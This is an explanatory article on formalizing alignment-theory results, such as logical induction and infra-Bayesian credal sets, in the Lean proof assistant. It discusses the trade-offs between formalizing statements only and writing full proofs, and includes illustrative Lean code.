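# Formalizing alignment theorems: statements only or full proofs

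## Formal statements, formal proofs and the stages between them

A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. Lean is one such program, and its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of formalized mathematics. One can formalize a theorem in Lean by writing the definitions and the statement and leaving the proof blank, or by writing the proof as well, until Lean accepts every step. Alignment theory is the mathematical side of the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and someone who has one of its theorems on paper must choose between these options or stop somewhere in between.

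The theorems come from several areas that share little mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and refines them over time. The algorithm works like a market whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, and the paper proves that it often learns patterns of truth and falsehood long before it has the resources to evaluate the sentences themselves. Infra-Bayesianism, which *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces, is a theory of agents that must learn and act when the true environment is not among the possibilities they can consider. Theorems about debate establish which questions a weaker judge will answer correctly when two AI systems argue before it and both play well. Program equilibrium studies games whose players submit programs that can read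 one another's source code, which can make cooperation stable where it otherwise would not be. The central result in expected utility theory is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

### A definition, a statement and a proof in Lean

A toy example is enough to show the parts. Suppose that a policy earns some whole number of points in each state of the world, and that one policy dominates another if it earns at least as much in every state. Dominance is transitive: if *u* dominates *v* and *v* dominates *w*, then *u* dominates *w*. In Lean this becomes:

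```lean
def Dominates (u v : Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, v s ≤ u s

theorem dominates_trans (u v w : Nat → Nat)
    (h₁ : Dominates u v) (h₂ : Dominates v w) :
    Dominates u w := by
  sorry
```

The first two lines are the definition. A policy is a function from states, which the natural numbers label, to points, and `Dominates u v` is the proposition that for every state `s` the payoff of `v` is at most that of `u`. The lines from `theorem` onward are the statement: a name, two hypotheses `h₁` and `h₂`, and a conclusion after the last colon. The proof should follow `by`, and the word `sorry` stands in for it. To finish the job one replaces `by sorry` with a single line:

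```lean
fun s => Nat.le_trans (h₂ s) (h₁ s)
```

In any state `s`, `w` earns at most what `v` earns, by the second hypothesis, and `v` earns at most what `u` earns, by the first. The library lemma `Nat.le_trans` then gives that `w` earns at most what `u` earns.

Trust in Lean rests on its kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions of Lean's logic and check them. For a definition or a statement, the kernel checks that the expression is well typed, meaning that each piece is the kind of thing its place requires. Lean would reject `v s ≤ u`, for example, because it compares a number with a whole function. For a proof, the kernel does much more. In Lean a proposition is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks that the proof has the type given by the statement. Every step must go back to earlier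 definitions and theorems, and finally to basic axioms and rules, which the tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* calls "a very high standard".

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, explains that the placeholder `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The kernel therefore accepts the proof, and the file compiles with a warning. Kyle Miller explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean users' forum, that people read `sorry` as an unfinished proof only by convention. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, added that proofs which use such unproved results compile too. The editor puts a double blue tick beside a proved theorem, even if a lemma it depends on relies on `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas. For a finished proof, the list contains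 at most three standard axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`), but it includes `sorryAx` if the proof or any lemma it depends on contains a placeholder.

The kernel does not check at any stage whether the statement is the one its author intended. Suppose the author of the toy example had mistakenly written `u s ≤ v s` in the definition. `Dominates u v` would then mean that `v` earns at least as much as `u`, the reverse of the intention. The definition would still be well typed and transitivity would still hold, so after swapping `h₁` and `h₂` in the proof, the author would have a complete, kernel-checked theorem about the wrong relation. In the manual, Lean's developers tell users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof, which the machine settles, from the question of what its statement means, which people have to settle.

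### Six stopping points

A formalization can stop at several stages between a bare definition and a finished proof, and these stages differ in what the kernel has accepted.

| Stage | Contents of the file | What the kernel has accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions alone | The concepts, with no theorem | The definitions are well typed |
| Statement with placeholder | Definitions and a theorem whose proof is `sorry` | The statement is well typed |
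| Statement with test lemmas | The same, plus small proved facts about the definitions | The test lemmas are true of the definitions as written |
| Proof skeleton | A proof of the theorem from lemmas, with `sorry` at some of the lemmas | The theorem follows from the lemmas |
| Proof from cited results | A theorem that takes results from the literature as hypotheses, with no placeholder | If the hypotheses hold, so does the conclusion |
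| Full proof | Every step | The theorem follows from the standard axioms |

A formalization can stop at definitions. Buzzard considered this option in the forum thread *formal abstracts*, which Bordg (2020) opened by asking whether Mathlib would accept statements without proofs. Johan Commelin answered that the library's roadmap directory was the only place that allowed some form of `sorry`, and Buzzard said he had thought of using it for definitions with no theorems. But van Doorn (2018), in *Formal Abstracts*, pointed out that some definitions name an object whose existence comes from a theorem, so an author has to do some proving before building them. For example, defining "the equilibrium of this game" requires knowing that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

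A formal statement with a placeholder for its proof can be very short even when the full proof is enormous. The *Introduction* to an older edition of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* defines the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a one-line formula, then asserts it as a theorem named `hard`, with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof.

Test lemmas are the cheapest protection against the sort of slip described above. For the toy, one might add:

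```lean
example : Dominates (fun _ => 1) (fun _ => 0) :=
  fun _ => Nat.zero_le 1
```

A policy that always earns one point should dominate a policy that always earns none. Proving this is immediate under the correct definition but impossible under the reversed one, because it would require 1 ≤ 0. This two-line test therefore catches an error that a full proof of the main theorem would not have caught. Errors in real definitions are less obvious. Van Doorn reported that one definition in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest packing of spheres, took nearly 40 revisions to get right, and that it is extremely difficult to get definitions correct until someone has proved theorems about them.

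The next two stages are easy to confuse because both leave hard results unproved. *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Imperial College London's plan for formalizing the theorem, sets out in an early chapter to reduce it to two deep results, one due to Mazur and one to Wiles. If an author writes this reduction in Lean and puts `sorry` at the two deep results, they have a skeleton. The kernel checks the reduction, but `#print axioms` reports `sorryAx` until someone fills the gaps. In the other stage, the author makes the missing result a hypothesis of the theorem. For example, `FermatLastTheorem.of_p_ge_5`, in Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, assumes that Fermat's claim holds for every prime exponent from 5 upwards and concludes that it holds in general. This theorem can have a complete proof, without `sorry`, because it asserts only the conditional.

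An alignment theorem whose paper proof relies on a published fixed-point theorem could be formalized either as a skeleton or with the published theorem as a hypothesis. The dependence appears in the list of axioms if the author uses a skeleton, and in the statement if the author uses a hypothesis. Every reader can see it in the statement, but a hurried one may still take the theorem for unconditional. The second method also carries a risk of its own, because if the author writes the cited result down wrongly and the hypothesis is false, the theorem is vacuous.

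For expected utility, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) reports the last stage, a complete machine-checked formalization of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that covers both the existence of a utility function and its uniqueness. A project can be free of placeholders without having reached that stage. formal-mathfin, a Lean library of mathematical finance, contains no `sorry` placeholders, but its maintainers label 19 of its 804 recorded results "reduced cores", which prove less than the results they are named after. They count 766 as proved in full. Readers therefore need a label like this, or a careful reading of each statement, to tell which stage a theorem has reached.

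### Open conjectures and theorems already proved on paper

People often speak of statement-only formalization as one activity. It covers two situations that call for different decisions.

If the result is an open conjecture, nobody has a proof to formalize. The author can write the definitions and the statement, add test lemmas, and perhaps prove special cases or show that the conjecture follows from another one, but the work then has to stop until someone solves the problem. The placeholder stands for a proof that nobody has found and that may not exist, since the conjecture could be false.

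If a result already has a proof on paper, the placeholder in a statement-only formalization marks work that someone chose to skip or postpone. Much of alignment theory is in this position. For example, a published proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra-Bayesianism revisits a result from the original papers on the subject and expands the three phases of the earlier proof into a series of lemmas and a proposition. Credal sets are the sets of probability distributions that the theory uses where ordinary Bayesian theory has a single distribution. A person formalizing that result could copy the lemmas into Lean as a skeleton for the proof. The logical induction properties also come with proofs. Stopping at the statement of such a theorem loses a useful check, because an existing argument that fails in Lean is a sign that the formal statement or the argument is wrong.

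Mathematicians have sometimes made that choice deliberately and on a large scale. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, but the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* could not fully certify the proof. According to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, Hales then spent 12 years formalizing it with a team of more than 20 people, finishing in 2015. By 2017 he had concluded that it was feasible to build a system that could represent the statements of all the theorems in the serious pure mathematics journals. That year he started Formal Abstracts, which aimed to formalize the main results of published papers without their proofs. The project did not get far. Van Doorn, who gave a talk on it in 2018, called it "vaporware" at that point, and its website still describes a design phase and a base library under development. The idea has since been revived for use with AI. Renaissance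 Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes a project, with Buzzard on its team, to formalize the statements of hundreds of recent, already proved theorems from top journals, partly as targets for systems that write formal proofs.

### The Formal Conjectures repository

The largest worked example of formalizing statements without proofs is Formal Conjectures, a repository of Lean files that Google DeepMind released in May 2025. Its maintainers had noticed a growing number of formalized theorems with proofs but few formalized statements of open conjectures, which have no known proofs. They gave three reasons for collecting these statements. The collection could serve as a benchmark for automated provers (AI systems that search for a proof or disproof of a formal statement) and for tools that translate informal mathematics into Lean. Formalizing a conjecture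 could clarify its exact meaning. Conjectures that were hard to formalize would also show which definitions Mathlib lacked.

A file in the repository looks much like the toy theorem above. The template in Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* has a reference to the source, a tag for the category, a tag for the mathematical subject, and a theorem that ends in `sorry`. Proofs are welcome only if they are very short, especially where they illuminate or test a definition, and the maintainers put lengthy ones outside the repository's scope. A contributor who knows of a longer formal proof attaches a link to it instead. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in the latest version of their paper *Formal Conjectures*, count 7,559 statements in five categories:

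| Category | Meaning | Statements | Proof in the repository | Proof linked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research open | No accepted solution | 1,642 | none | none |
| Research solved | Accepted solution, on paper or formal | 2,923 | 150 | 1,084 |
| Textbook | Supporting textbook results | 242 | 132 | 26 |
| Test | Checks that a definition or statement behaves as it should | 2,144 | 2,103 | 6 |
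| API | Basic facts about a new definition | 608 | 596 | 2 |

The table includes both of the situations described earlier, and the open conjectures are the smaller group. Of the 2,923 solved problems, 1,689, more than half, have a solution that mathematicians accept but no known formal proof. Calling the repository statement-only is also a little misleading, because nearly 3,000 of its entries, about two in five, have a finished proof. Most of these are test lemmas and basic facts about definitions. The maintainers' practice at scale is therefore closer to the third stage than to the second, because they leave the proof of the main theorem blank and prove small results around it.

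The totals can also overstate the number of problems, because they count formal statements and one problem can produce several, including special cases, variants and tests.

Some open problems need an answer as well as a proof. When a problem asks for a number, Firsching and colleagues leave one placeholder for the value and another for the proof that it is right. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the value is a useful answer. For example, if a problem asks which numbers have a certain property, a solver could answer "the set of numbers with that property" and prove that correct. For questions of the form "is it true that P?", the file states P, and a solver may prove either P or its negation. Automated provers have already settled some of the open problems, and some of their proofs exposed errors in the formal statements.

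The repository's subject matter limits its use as a model for alignment theory. Firsching and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward famous conjectures and toward the problems of Paul Erdős, which supply 3,424 of the statements. Number theory accounts for 4,689 statements and combinatorics for 2,372, compared with 120 for mathematical logic and foundations (a statement can have more than one subject). The collection's contents also depend on what Mathlib already defines, although the maintainers keep a side library of 251 files for notions it lacks, including Turing machines and several kinds of density for sets of whole numbers. Mathlib usually has the definitions needed to state a conjecture about primes, but a theorem about traders, credal sets or programs that read each other needs many new definitions before anyone can state it.

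## Writing the definitions and statement of an alignment theorem

Logical induction is a good example because its central definition is one sentence long, and nearly every term in that sentence needs its own definition. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, a share in a logical sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of one half. A slow process proves theorems day by day. A sequence of prices meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.

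The paper gives the criterion first and then explains its terms. A Lean file has to define the terms first, because Lean rejects a definition that mentions anything still undefined. Nobody seems to have published a Lean version of logical induction, though a little-known repository would be easy to miss. The code below is therefore only an illustration. It stays close to Lean's notation but leaves out some bookkeeping, and it has not been compiled.

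### Sentences, theorems and worlds

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
inductive Sentence
  | atom : Atom → Sentence
  | not  : Sentence → Sentence
  | and  : Sentence → Sentence → Sentence
  | or   : Sentence → Sentence → Sentence
  | imp  : Sentence → Sentence → Sentence

structure DeductiveProcess where
  D      : ℕ → Finset Sentence
  nested : ∀ n, D n ⊆ D (n + 1)

def World := Atom → Bool

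def Plausible (w : World) (S : Finset Sentence) : Prop :=
  ∀ φ ∈ S, w.truth φ = 1
```

Garrabrant and colleagues build sentences from "prime" sentences using the usual connectives. In a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, a prime sentence is a basic equation or relation, or any sentence that begins with a quantifier. "Some number is even and prime" is therefore treated as a single atom, and its internal structure is ignored. The listing follows them by leaving the type `Atom` unspecified.

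The author could instead define the full language of first-order logic. Some later theorems in the paper need it, because they concern a reasoner's beliefs about computations and about its own beliefs, and they assume a theory that can represent computable functions. Formalized Formal Logic, a Lean library that contains soundness, completeness and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, would be a natural base for formalizing them. The open type is the better choice for existence and convergence, the two theorems treated below, because they use none of this and because open atoms are more general. The paper mentions that some atoms could stand for bits in a webcam image, so that one market would predict both mathematics and the camera feed.

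A deductive process is a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, and `D n` contains the theorems proved by day `n`. In the paper's standard example, the set for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Days start at 1 in the paper and Lean's natural numbers start at 0, but this causes no problems if the author shifts all the indices consistently. The paper also requires the sequence to be computable. The listing leaves this requirement out of the structure so that the author can add it as a hypothesis only to the theorems that depend on it.

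The code defines worlds differently from the paper. In the paper, a world is an arbitrary assignment of true or false to every sentence, and a second definition picks out the worlds that respect the connectives. In the listing, a world assigns values only to atoms, and a function `truth` computes the value of every compound sentence by truth tables, giving 1 for true and 0 for false. Each assignment to the atoms extends to compound sentences in exactly one way that respects the connectives, so both approaches give the same worlds. Code that used the paper's definition could be compared with the paper line by line, but the listing's definition makes it impossible to write down a world that violates the connectives, so later lemmas don't need to assume that a world respects them.

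A world is plausible on day `n` if it makes everything in `D n` true, but it may still be impossible. For example, a world can make "every number is even" true and "3 is even" false, because the two sentences are unrelated atoms in propositional logic. Only the deductive process can rule out such a world, so the paper requires a process for a first-order theory to list the axioms of first-order logic among its theorems.

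### Prices, traders and holdings

Each sentence has a price on each day, which is a rational number between 0 and 1. Rational numbers suit a theory about computation because a program can write them down and compare them exactly. They have a drawback only in the convergence theorem, which must treat the limit as a real number because a sequence of rational prices can approach an irrational limit. Real-valued prices would avoid this conversion but make "computable" harder to define.

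A trader issues an order each day. The order 3φ − 2ψ means "buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ", and if φ costs 40 cents and ψ 30 cents, it costs 60 cents. The quantities in an order may depend on the prices up to and including that day, but only continuously, because a discontinuous strategy can keep the market from clearing when a sentence refers to its own price. For example, let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, and consider a trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. This trader buys or sells at every price, so no price clears the market. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

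```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
inductive Feature
  | price : ℕ → Sentence → Feature     -- the price of a sentence on a day
  | const : ℚ → Feature
  | add   : Feature → Feature → Feature
  | mul   : Feature → Feature → Feature
  | max   : Feature → Feature → Feature
  | recip : Feature → Feature          -- ξ becomes 1 / max 1 ξ

structure Trader where
  order  : ℕ → List (Feature × Sentence)
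  noPeek : ∀ n, ∀ (ξ, φ) ∈ order n, ξ.lastDay ≤ n

def worth (T : Trader) (P : Prices) (w : World) (n : ℕ) : ℚ :=
  ∑ i ≤ n, ∑ (ξ, φ) ∈ T.order i, ξ.eval P * (w.truth φ - P i φ)
```

Garrabrant and colleagues restrict traders to expressions built from past prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, maximum and a reciprocal that never divides by anything below 1. The type `Feature` copies that list. The definition could instead allow a quantity to be any continuous function of the price history, which would match the motivation and use the continuity already in Mathlib. But a program cannot output an arbitrary function, and the paper points out that no program can enumerate all the continuous ones. Every operation in `Feature` preserves continuity, so continuity can be proved as a lemma and the definition does not need to require it.

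The field `noPeek` corresponds to the paper's requirement that a strategy for day *n* use no price later than day *n*. Without it, traders could use future prices. In the paper, every order also has a cash term, which records what the trader paid or received and is determined by the other terms. The listing doesn't store cash. Instead, `worth` counts each share as its value in the world `w` minus its price on the day of purchase. If the trader had a separate cash field, the definition would need another condition to stop that field from recording money that no trade had earned.

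### Exploitation and the criterion

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
def Exploits (T : Trader) (P : Prices) (D : DeductiveProcess) : Prop :=
  let V := {x | ∃ n w, Plausible w (D n) ∧ x = worth T P w n}
  BddBelow V ∧ ¬ BddAbove V

def LogicalInductor (C : Set Trader) (P : Prices)
    (D : DeductiveProcess) : Prop :=
  ComputablePrices P ∧ ∀ T ∈ C, ¬ Exploits T P D
```

The set `V` contains the value of the trader's holdings on every day, in every world that was plausible on that day. The trader exploits the prices if `V` has a lower bound but no upper bound. Roughly, the trader can win without limit while risking only a finite amount.

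Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until the process proves the sentence, some plausible worlds make it false, and in those worlds the trader is down 50 cents for every share. If the proof arrives on day 100, the lowest value the trader's holdings ever have in a plausible world is −$49.50, on day 99. From day 100 on, every plausible world makes the sentence true and the holdings gain 50 cents a day forever, so the trader exploits the market. If the process never settled the sentence, the losses in the pessimistic worlds would have no limit either, and the trader would not exploit the market.

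Valuing holdings by their worth in plausible worlds, rather than by what has been paid out, matters when the process never decides a sentence. The paper gives an example with two sentences φ and ψ, neither provable, although "φ or ψ" is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least ten dollars, a gain of at least five dollars. Neither sentence will ever pay out, but a trader who could keep repeating the purchase would exploit the market.

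The author can write the definition with sets and bounds, as above, or spell out the quantifiers by stating that some number lies below every value and that for every number, some value lies above it. The set version is easier to check because it matches the paper almost symbol for symbol. The quantifier version is easier to use in a proof, and a short lemma can prove the two equivalent. Small changes to either version, such as fixing one world in advance, produce criteria that look similar but mean something different.

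The definition of `LogicalInductor` takes the class of efficient traders as a parameter, `C`. In the paper, this class consists of the traders computable in polynomial time.

### Existence and convergence

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
theorem exists_inductor (D : DeductiveProcess) (hD : ComputableProcess D) :
    ∃ P, LogicalInductor PolyTime P D := by
  sorry

theorem inductor_converges (D : DeductiveProcess)
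    (hw : ∀ n, ∃ w, Plausible w (D n))
    (P : Prices) (hP : LogicalInductor PolyTime P D) (φ : Sentence) :
    ∃ x : ℝ, Tendsto (fun n => (P n φ : ℝ)) atTop (𝓝 x) := by
  sorry
```

The first theorem is the paper's main result, that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The paper's version is slightly stronger, since its inductor assigns a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences on any day. An author who wants the full result should add that to the conclusion. The second theorem states that the price of each sentence converges, and is included as an example of the dozens of properties that the paper derives from the criterion.

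A condition in the definition of a logical inductor strengthens the existence theorem but weakens the convergence theorem. Without `ComputablePrices`, prices that no machine could produce would satisfy the existence theorem, even though the paper's central finding is a computable algorithm. The convergence theorem would cover more sequences of prices, and it would still be true because its proof never uses the fact that the prices are computable. Moving the condition from the definition to the existence theorem would therefore make convergence a little more general, but the definition would no longer match the paper's.

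The hypothesis `hw` requires that some world remain plausible on every day, which means the process never contradicts itself. Existence doesn't need this hypothesis, but convergence does. The paper assumes a consistent theory at the start of its section on properties, not in the convergence theorem, so someone copying the theorem into Lean could easily miss the assumption. Without it, the formal statement of convergence is false. Once a process emits a contradiction, no world is plausible and the set `V` gains no more values. Each trader's values then come from finitely many days, so they have an upper bound and no trader exploits the prices. Prices that alternate forever between 0 and 1 would therefore count as a logical inductor, even though they do not converge.

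Convergence has a short proof idea. If the price of φ fell below *p* − ε infinitely often and rose above *p* + ε infinitely often, a trader could exploit the market by buying low and selling high, always holding between zero and one share. It would never spend more than a dollar net, and each swing would add to its cash. Proving existence requires constructing a market that no trader in the class can exploit. A smaller class makes that construction easier, but the class must still contain the trader used in the convergence proof. The definition of "efficiently computable" determines which traders are in the class, so it is the most consequential choice in the file.

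### Polynomial time or any enumerable class of traders

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence efficiently computable if some program, given *n*, outputs the *n*th item in a number of steps polynomial in *n* itself. Complexity theorists usually measure time against the number of digits in the input. Under that convention, traders would have too little time to write down a list of *n* items or a strategy that refers to *n* days of prices.

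To define `PolyTime` faithfully, the author needs a model of a machine, a way to encode orders as strings, and a bound on running time. Mathlib has had a definition of polynomial-time computation by a Turing machine for years, so writing the statement is feasible. Proving that particular traders belong to the class is harder, and it affects the choice of `Feature`. In the paper's convergence proof, the formula for the trader's holdings on day *n* contains the holdings of day *n* − 1 three times. If a feature is a tree, as in the listing, the expression triples in length every day, and no polynomial-time program can print it. In the paper, a strategy can instead be a list of equations, each of which may refer to earlier ones. An author can represent features that way or rearrange the formula so that the old holdings appear only once. If *a* is the strength of the signal to buy and *b* the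 strength of the signal to sell, the new holdings are *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) times the old. The theorem compiles with a placeholder proof under either representation, so the author has to notice the problem without help from the compiler.

The alternative is to leave polynomial time out and state existence for any list of traders that a program can generate:

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
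theorem exists_unexploited (T : ℕ → Trader) (hT : ComputableList T)
    (D : DeductiveProcess) (hD : ComputableProcess D) :
    ∃ P, ComputablePrices P ∧ ∀ k, ¬ Exploits (T k) P D := by
  sorry
```

The existence proof supports this version, because it uses polynomial time at only one point. The paper lists all pairs of a Turing machine and a polynomial, runs each machine for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and substitutes an empty order if the machine has not produced a valid one by then. This gives a computable list that contains every efficient trader, and the rest of the construction uses only that list. It gives each trader a range of budgets, combines all the budgeted traders with shrinking weights into one large "trading firm", and sets each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit these prices, the firm could too, but its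 gains are too small for that.

For existence, the general version has major advantages and almost no drawbacks. Its statement needs no machine model beyond ordinary computability, it covers stricter limits such as linear time, and the paper's theorem follows from it once someone proves that the polynomial-time traders form such a list. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework is not tied to polynomial time.

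For the class of traders to be "enumerable", the hypothesis `hT` must mean that one program computes the order of trader *k* on day *n* from *k* and *n*. Countability is not enough. The class of all computable traders is countable, but if the process lists the theorems of arithmetic, then for any computable prices, some trader in the class can exploit them. For each day, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 50 cents. If the prices are computable, a computable trader can work out that price beforehand and place a fixed order, buying if it is below 50 cents and selling otherwise. The trader gains at least 50 cents each time, and it never risks more than a dollar if it waits until the process has settled one such sentence before betting on the next.

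For the properties, the general version costs more. A theorem about every class `C` must list the traders that its proof uses:

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
theorem class_converges (C : Set Trader)
    (hC : ∀ φ p ε, 0 < ε → swingTrader φ p ε ∈ C)
    (D : DeductiveProcess) (hw : ∀ n, ∃ w, Plausible w (D n))
    (P : Prices) (hP : LogicalInductor C P D) (φ : Sentence) :
    ∃ x : ℝ, Tendsto (fun n => (P n φ : ℝ)) atTop (𝓝 x) := by
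  sorry
```

`swingTrader` is the trader that buys low and sells high, and the extra hypothesis it needs is modest, but the hypothesis grows quickly for other properties. *Provability induction*, one of the paper's best-known results, concerns a program that efficiently writes out a sequence of theorems, the *n*th by day *n*. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* then tends to 1, even if its proof appears only much later. There are now efficiency conditions on both the traders and the sequence, and the author must relate the two. The trader in the proof must also check which of its earlier purchases the deductive process has settled. This check could take too long, so on day *n* the trader runs it for only *n* steps and, if it hasn't finished, treats the purchase as possibly still open. A general class of traders would have to include ones that can run time-limited simulations of other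 programs.

By the time the author has listed enough hypotheses of this kind for all the properties, the list describes something very like polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for its convenient closure properties, and they note that a market built from linear-time traders would lose some of the results. There may also be no class that satisfies all the hypotheses, in which case the theorem is vacuous because it applies to nothing. To rule this out, someone has to exhibit a class that satisfies them, and the obvious candidate is the class of polynomial-time traders, which the author was trying to avoid formalizing.

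A mixed design fits the mathematics best. The file keeps `C` as a parameter in the definitions, states existence for any computable list, and states each property with the traders it needs. It defines `PolyTime` separately, with lemmas that connect it to the existence and property statements. In a statement-only formalization, the lemmas can be placeholders, so the only extra work is defining `PolyTime`. Without that definition, the result is still a worthwhile theorem about markets, but it is not yet about the paper's logical inductors.

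### Credal sets and the choice of topology

Infra-Bayesianism raises a different difficulty, because the key choice may not be visible in the statement. The introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* develops most of the theory for credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. If an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, its credal set contains every distribution in that range. A bet that pays 1 on heads then has a *lower expectation* of 0.4, which is its expected value under the worst distribution in the set.

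```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation; X is a compact metric space
structure CredalSet where
  members  : Set (ProbabilityMeasure X)
  nonempty : members.Nonempty
  closed   : IsClosed members
  convex   : ∀ m ∈ members, ∀ m' ∈ members, ∀ t ∈ Icc 0 1,
               mix t m m' ∈ members

def lowerExp (θ : CredalSet) (f : X → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  sInf {r | ∃ m ∈ θ.members, r = ∫ x, f x ∂m}

theorem lowerExp_attained (θ : CredalSet) (f : X → ℝ) (hf : Continuous f) :
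    ∃ m ∈ θ.members, ∫ x, f x ∂m = lowerExp θ f := by
  sorry
```

The field `nonempty` is needed because the empty set is closed and convex, and Lean gives the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers the value 0. Without the field, the empty set would count as a credal set and assign every bet a lower expectation of 0, purely because of Lean's convention. The author also has to write out convexity by hand or use the definition from a vector space that contains the probability distributions, since they do not form a vector space themselves (adding two of them gives a total probability of 2).

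The formalization must also use either losses or payoffs. The sequence uses losses, so the worst case is a maximum and the agent picks the policy that minimizes it. If values lie between 0 and 1, replacing *f* by 1 − *f* converts between the two conventions. Losses match the source, while lower expectations are more familiar in the wider study of imprecise probability.

The word "closed" has no meaning until the author fixes a topology, a rule for when a sequence of distributions approaches another. Under the weak topology, distributions converge if the expected value of every continuous function converges. Under the total variation topology, the probabilities of all events must converge uniformly. Suppose that outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, and take the set of all distributions that give the exact outcome 0 no probability. This set is convex and closed under total variation, but it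 is not closed under the weak topology, since the distributions that put all their probability on 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on converge weakly to the one that puts it all on 0. Let the payoff equal the outcome. The lower expectation is then 0, because distributions in the set have expected payoffs arbitrarily close to 0, but none has an expected payoff of exactly 0. The theorem `lowerExp_attained` is therefore false under total variation. It is true under the weak topology, because a closed set of distributions on a compact space is then compact and a continuous function on it reaches its minimum.

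Lean attaches a topology to a type in the background, so the text of a theorem that uses `IsClosed members` does not show which topology is meant. Mathlib's type of probability measures comes with the weak topology, which is the right one here. An author who defines a separate type of distributions could end up with a different one.

More ambitious theorems require several topologies. A hypothesis in the theory assigns each policy a credal set over infinite histories of actions and observations, and one basic result is that this assignment is continuous. To state this result, the author needs a metric on histories under which two histories are closer the later they first differ. That metric gives a topology on distributions over histories, which gives one on credal sets. Policies also need a topology. A theorem about learning would also require time-discounted losses, a notion of regret,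 and a prior over hypotheses.

The author must also decide how general to make the definitions. The final part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* goes beyond credal sets to broader objects called contributions and supracontributions, and uses them for Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles in which the environment depends on the agent's policy. A file that uses only credal sets is simpler and is enough for the earlier results, but someone would have to rework its basic definitions before stating the later ones.

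### Missing libraries

A teaching page, *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, puts Mathlib in 2026 at about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. Most of the code above relies on Mathlib's material on rational numbers, finite sums, bounds, limits and probability measures. Formalization takes much more work when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions and theorems.

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into the language of a proof assistant. Most work on it translates one statement at a time. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this looks manageable only because people have already built the library that the statements depend on. The paper uses Euclidean geometry as an example and divides it into four layers. The first layer contains primitive notions, such as points, and the axioms that govern them. The second contains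 derived notions, such as angles and triangles. The third contains notation, lemmas and proof tools, and the fourth contains the theorems. The best method the paper reports translates 71.4 percent of the statements in the fourth layer, with humans supplying the first three. Min, He and colleagues know of no method that attempts to produce those three layers.

The history of formalization supports them. According to Min and colleagues, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project that took a year and a half, had to formalize substantial parts of the new field of condensed mathematics before anyone could state its target theorem. By contrast, an AI-assisted project formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks, using the complex analysis and number theory already in Mathlib. In such projects, human experts generally first break the argument into a detailed plan of small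 lemmas.

One of their results gives reason to doubt that alignment theory can be left to an automatic translator. Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, a model trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean, scored 0.0 percent on a geometry benchmark outside Mathlib, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 20.6 percent. Specialized training seems to have made the model dependent on Mathlib's vocabulary, which also lacks traders and credal sets. The evidence is limited because the paper argues for a research programme and both scores come from elementary geometry. Its claim about missing methods could also soon be outdated, since the field changes from month to month. Still, the paper identifies no benchmark for whole theories and only one dedicated to definitions, which contains 86 of them, so claims of progress on this part of the work would be hard to check.

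For logical induction, the main gap is complexity theory. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) plan a library that would do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. They describe the existing computer science in Lean as quite limited, and they know of only one earlier systematic effort to formalize the complexity of algorithms in Lean, which focused on computations that consult a random oracle. They plan to include Turing machines with limits on time and other resources, which `PolyTime` needs.

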